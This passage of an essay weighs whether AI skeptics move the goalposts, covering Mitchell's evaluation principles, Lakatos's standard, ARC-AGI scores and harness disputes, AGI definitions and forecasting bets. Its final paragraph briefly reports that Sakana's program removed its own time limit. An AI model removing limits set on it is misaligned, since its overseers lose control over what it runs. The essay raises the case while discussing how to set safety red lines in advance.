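Mitchell stated her standards as six general principles in a December 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. She said researchers should watch for their tendency to see human qualities in machines, run control experiments to test rival explanations, and vary the test items. They should also ask how a system gets its answers, distinguish what it can do from how it performs on a particular task, and study failures and publish negative results.

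She took these principles from psychologists who study animals and babies, and one of her examples bears on the charge of moving the goalposts. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it back down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, and found that infants seemed to prefer whichever scene had the bouncing. The lead researcher on the original study answered in 2015 that the second group's puppets might not have looked as if they were trying to climb. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. As in this case, revising a test after someone passes it can be ordinary science rather than moving the goalposts, provided that researchers on the other side can challenge the revision too, as Webb and his colleagues did.

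Mitchell thinks this back-and-forth is too rare in AI. She writes that people who publish deflating results, herself included, get labelled "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and are told their findings aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She objects to using speculation about future systems as a reason to ignore evidence about present ones.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Mitchell argues that AI's abilities are uneven in a way that human abilities are not. Someone who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but an AI system may excel at one task and fail at a similar one. One of her examples is a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and additions like this made several models do much worse. She also argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide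 to how well AI will do actual jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there is a shortage of them.

Mitchell was already using driverless cars in 2021 to show how much harder the real world is than a game, which counts against reading this as a retreat from tests to the workplace. A better objection is that "jagged" can describe almost any set of results. A skeptic can call any success a peak and still treat the failures as the real finding. The idea is testable only when skeptics specify failures, such as the one with the kiwis, that researchers can check for in later models.

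### From Atari to Erdős

Mitchell's position has shifted most on transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned in one area to another. In 2021 she said that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero couldn't transfer their brilliance to anything else, and she described general intelligence as the ability to adapt concepts to new situations. In July 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her of the remark and asked whether it was still true. An AI model had recently solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős had left unsolved, by combining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell answered that she didn't know how to talk about transfer when a system has trained on everything, especially in a field like mathematics.

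Her critics can fairly say that her clear demand became vague just as a machine seemed to meet it. She had raised the same concern in her 2023 column, where she warned that test questions might be in a model's training data. But that concern doesn't apply very well here, because nobody had solved the problem before, so the training data could not have contained the solution. The data did cover the mathematics that the solution drew on, but any mathematician who solved the problem would have known that mathematics too.

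Mitchell still acknowledged the achievement. She called it creative to bring two unexpected things together and make them work, and said she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could get AI this far. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried and how it had recognised the right one. It reminded her of EURISKO, an early program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a human to pick the few interesting results out of the junk. The comparison is loose, because the new model was answering a question that mathematicians already thought worth asking.

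She also asked whether success in pure mathematics would lead to success in other fields or prove as narrow as Deep Blue's success at chess. Solving more mathematics problems wouldn't answer that, because she was asking about fields where questions are open-ended and nothing like a proof is available.

Her comparison with Deep Blue already fails in one respect, because the language models that now do mathematics can also hold a conversation and write software. Her question implies that comparable success in fields such as biology could count against her. But she didn't say how much success would be enough, so she could still make the same argument if AI succeeds in those fields.

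## How can a justified change of test be told from an excuse?

A skeptic who asks for one more kind of success may have learned something from the last one, or may just be stalling. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from May 2026, compares AI milestones to false summits, the points on a mountain that look like the top until a climber reaches them. To distinguish learning from stalling, it proposes a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who asked how scientists should respond when a prediction fails. He called a research programme progressive if its supporters change their theory in ways that yield new predictions, and degenerating if their changes only protect the theory from the evidence.

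### Neptune and the epicycles

In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed Uranus straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, who believed the planets revolved around the Earth, had dealt with awkward observations by adding epicycles, small circles that a planet traces while travelling around a larger one. The epicycles fitted the known motions but, according to the essay, failed to predict new phenomena.

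Both groups were protecting a theory they already believed. The difference is that Galle might have found nothing. That happened when astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Proposing Vulcan was still reasonable, because it gave observers a specific place to look. A skeptic's new test can likewise be legitimate even if it turns out to be mistaken.

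The essay also shows how a new criterion can be justified even though nobody stated it in advance. A student in the author's graduate seminar had made close friends online through text alone. Because of thinking about AI companions, the student noticed that such friends expect to meet if one of them travels nearby, and feel hurt if the other doesn't get in touch. Chatbots prompted this observation, but anyone can check it by asking people who have online friends, so the criterion doesn't rest solely on the fact that machines fail it.

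### Chollet's definition and three sets of puzzles

The essay's main example of a progressive programme is ARC. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with and how much experience it needed. Skill at a fixed task can't show this, because engineers can raise that skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

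Chollet used this definition to explain the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range. Mitchell drew a similar lesson from Deep Blue five years later, but Chollet had also said what the machine was missing. His critics can still reply that a skill counts as intelligence regardless of how a system acquired it.

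The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were meant to be impossible to prepare for. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format in 2025 but combined several rules in one puzzle, or made each step depend on the one before. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few controls. They must discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

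The table compares scores from around the time each test launched with high scores since. The launch scores for the first two tests come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), and the launch score for the third comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The December 2026 scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

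| | People | AI near launch | High AI score since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 20% (2020) | 88% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of attempts succeeded | 3% (May 2025) | 91% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | solved every game; their move counts set the 100% mark | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81% or 100%, depending on the setup (December 2026) |

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for five years. Between 2020 and early 2024, language models grew more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score reached only about 34 per cent. Scores rose much faster on the later versions. The AI startup Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within nine months of the test's release, a score that The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described as well beyond human level.

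### Is the series progressive?

The timing supports Chollet's case. He and his colleagues had found flaws in the original ARC test, so they began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before OpenAI's o3 did well on the original. Together, the entries to the 2020 competition had solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. The organisers had also used the same hidden puzzles in four competitions, so competitors could learn about the puzzles from their scores.

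The foundation gives machines credit when they succeed, too. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes o1 and o3 as the first systems to show some real ability to reason about new problems. It also suggests that recent models did well on the older puzzles partly because they had trained on similar ones. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on grids of bare numbers, referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt did not mention the colours.

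The first objection is that ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score at launch is partly a product of that choice. The astronomers derived Neptune's position from a theory, whereas ARC's designers search for a gap between human and AI performance and build the next test there. The foundation's paper calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". The designers also dropped any ARC-AGI-2 puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the claim that humans can solve all of it means that at least two people solved each puzzle. About a third of individual attempts failed.

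The March 2026 paper makes a claim that later results could undermine. It argues that the reasoning of current AI models depends on their knowledge of a field, whereas human reasoning doesn't, and that the models show limited ability in new fields. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, by turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. The limit now looks less fundamental than the paper suggested, and researchers in a progressive programme should acknowledge that before moving to a new test.

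The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people could do the tasks in earlier versions in minutes. If most people can't do the new ones, the series will no longer measure abilities that people have and machines lack.

On balance, the essay is right to call the series progressive, because the definition has stayed the same since 2019 and the designers count machine successes as successes. The tiny launch scores that skeptics like to quote are much weaker evidence. They show that a gap existed somewhere, but the designers had set out to find one.

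### What to ask about a new test

If someone proposes a new test but stated the criterion behind it before machines succeeded, as Chollet did, they haven't moved the goalposts. A criterion stated later may still be a discovery, like the one about online friends, but it needs support from something other than the machine's success.

It also matters whether people would pass the new test. If they wouldn't, a machine's failure can't show that it lacks something people have. Mitchell's five-part version of ARC still has no human results to compare with a machine's.

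Critics should also be able to say what result would count as a pass. In the ARC-AGI-3 paper, an AI system passes if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, in hidden games it has not seen before. But people still disagreed about the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". OpenAI replied, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 per cent on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in the game.

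The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3 and 100 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

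Finally, a good test should predict failures elsewhere, which is harder if AI's abilities are as uneven as Mitchell says. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect the same unevenness. They conclude that neither surprising errors alone nor a high score on one type of test shows whether a system has general intelligence. A skeptic who thinks a failure reveals a deeper weakness should therefore name other tasks that the system will do badly on for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent would have been a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, because by then the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

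### Predictions with dates

Skeptics can avoid much of this argument by committing themselves in advance. In a 2017 essay, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. One named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. The forecast seems to have held, but only just, since a machine reached 90 per cent in 2019. The question is useful because the feat must be the *least* impressive one. Anyone can safely predict that AI won't cure all disease by next year, but a forecast near the limit of what machines can do shows whether the forecaster knows where that limit is.

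Gary Marcus has taken a similar risk. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks, and Marcus bet that AI would not be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet is still open, and the loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus or $20,000 if it is Brundage. One of the tasks, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks very achievable after this year's AI results in mathematics. The two men could more easily disagree about whether a machine has succeeded at others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

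Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. The result counts against the forecasters' judgement of how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't commit them to the view that a gold medal proves general intelligence, because a person can predict that a machine will fail a test without promising to be convinced if it passes.

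### Lowering the bar

AI companies face the opposite charge, that they weaken the definition of AGI until their products meet it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or might be imminent. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the field used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines and humans apart, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

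OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI highlighted the higher puzzle score but published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. OpenAI had therefore stated a criterion in advance but not reported the most relevant result. This charge doesn't apply to everyone who says AGI is here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, has argued since 2023 that large language models already have general intelligence, because they can do things nobody directly trained them to do.

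Some of the researchers who disagree use questionable standards. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That is a reason to deny that Astra is superhuman, but a human-level machine might fit the same description. His other complaint, that it lacks a creative spark, is more relevant but harder to test. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. People easily meet that standard, and it is close to the one Chollet published in 2019.

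*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies several families of definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions that measure performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on learning efficiency or a human-like range of abilities, and it was inconclusive under those based on economic work. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who may change it. A financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong, but it is a reason to have outsiders apply it. The ARC Prize Foundation has an interest too, since its work depends on finding a gap between human and AI abilities that is still worth measuring.

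### Doing without the human yardstick

Another response is to stop asking how close machines are to people. José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues proposed this in *The next Turing tests*, published in *Science* in August 2026. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, they want evaluators to ask instead whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or causes them to lose skills, and whether using it benefits society as a whole.

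This proposal would make some disputes about goalposts unnecessary. A school choosing an AI tutor needs to know whether pupils learn more over several years, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the tutor is intelligent. But people can move these goalposts too, for example by deciding after a good result that the wrong pupils took part. The proposal also doesn't answer the older question of whether machines could replace people at most kinds of work, which still requires comparing the two.

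### Warnings about particular abilities

Williams describes a skepticism that doesn't depend on denying what machines can do. His responsible skeptic doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world within a few years. But this skeptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could copy. Williams broadly sympathises with the skeptic's doubts but thinks they show, at most, that believers are wrong about speed and scale. He knows of no decisive argument against the believers, so he wants policymakers to take seriously the possibility that they are right.

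This moves the disagreement to questions that dates and measurements can help settle. It also suggests an answer to Alexander's worry that people will explain away every sign of danger. People could define a red line by a particular ability, without using the word "intelligence". Williams mentions that AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. A government could decide in advance to restrict access to any system that can do this, and saying "it's only pattern matching" would not exempt the system. Aguilera Briones likewise notes that researchers can study how AI systems behave and what risks they pose without settling what AGI means.

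Naming an ability doesn't remove every excuse. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can look much weaker in one harness than in another. A safety test should use the higher score, because somebody will eventually find the better setup. People can also move a red line after a system crosses it, so they need to agree beforehand on what will happen and who will decide. Some of Alexander's examples concern what a system tends to do, which a test of ability can't measure. When Sakana's program removed its own time limit, everyone could see that it was able to, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. A rule would have helped only if people had agreed in advance to treat removing a limit as a warning, whatever the reason.
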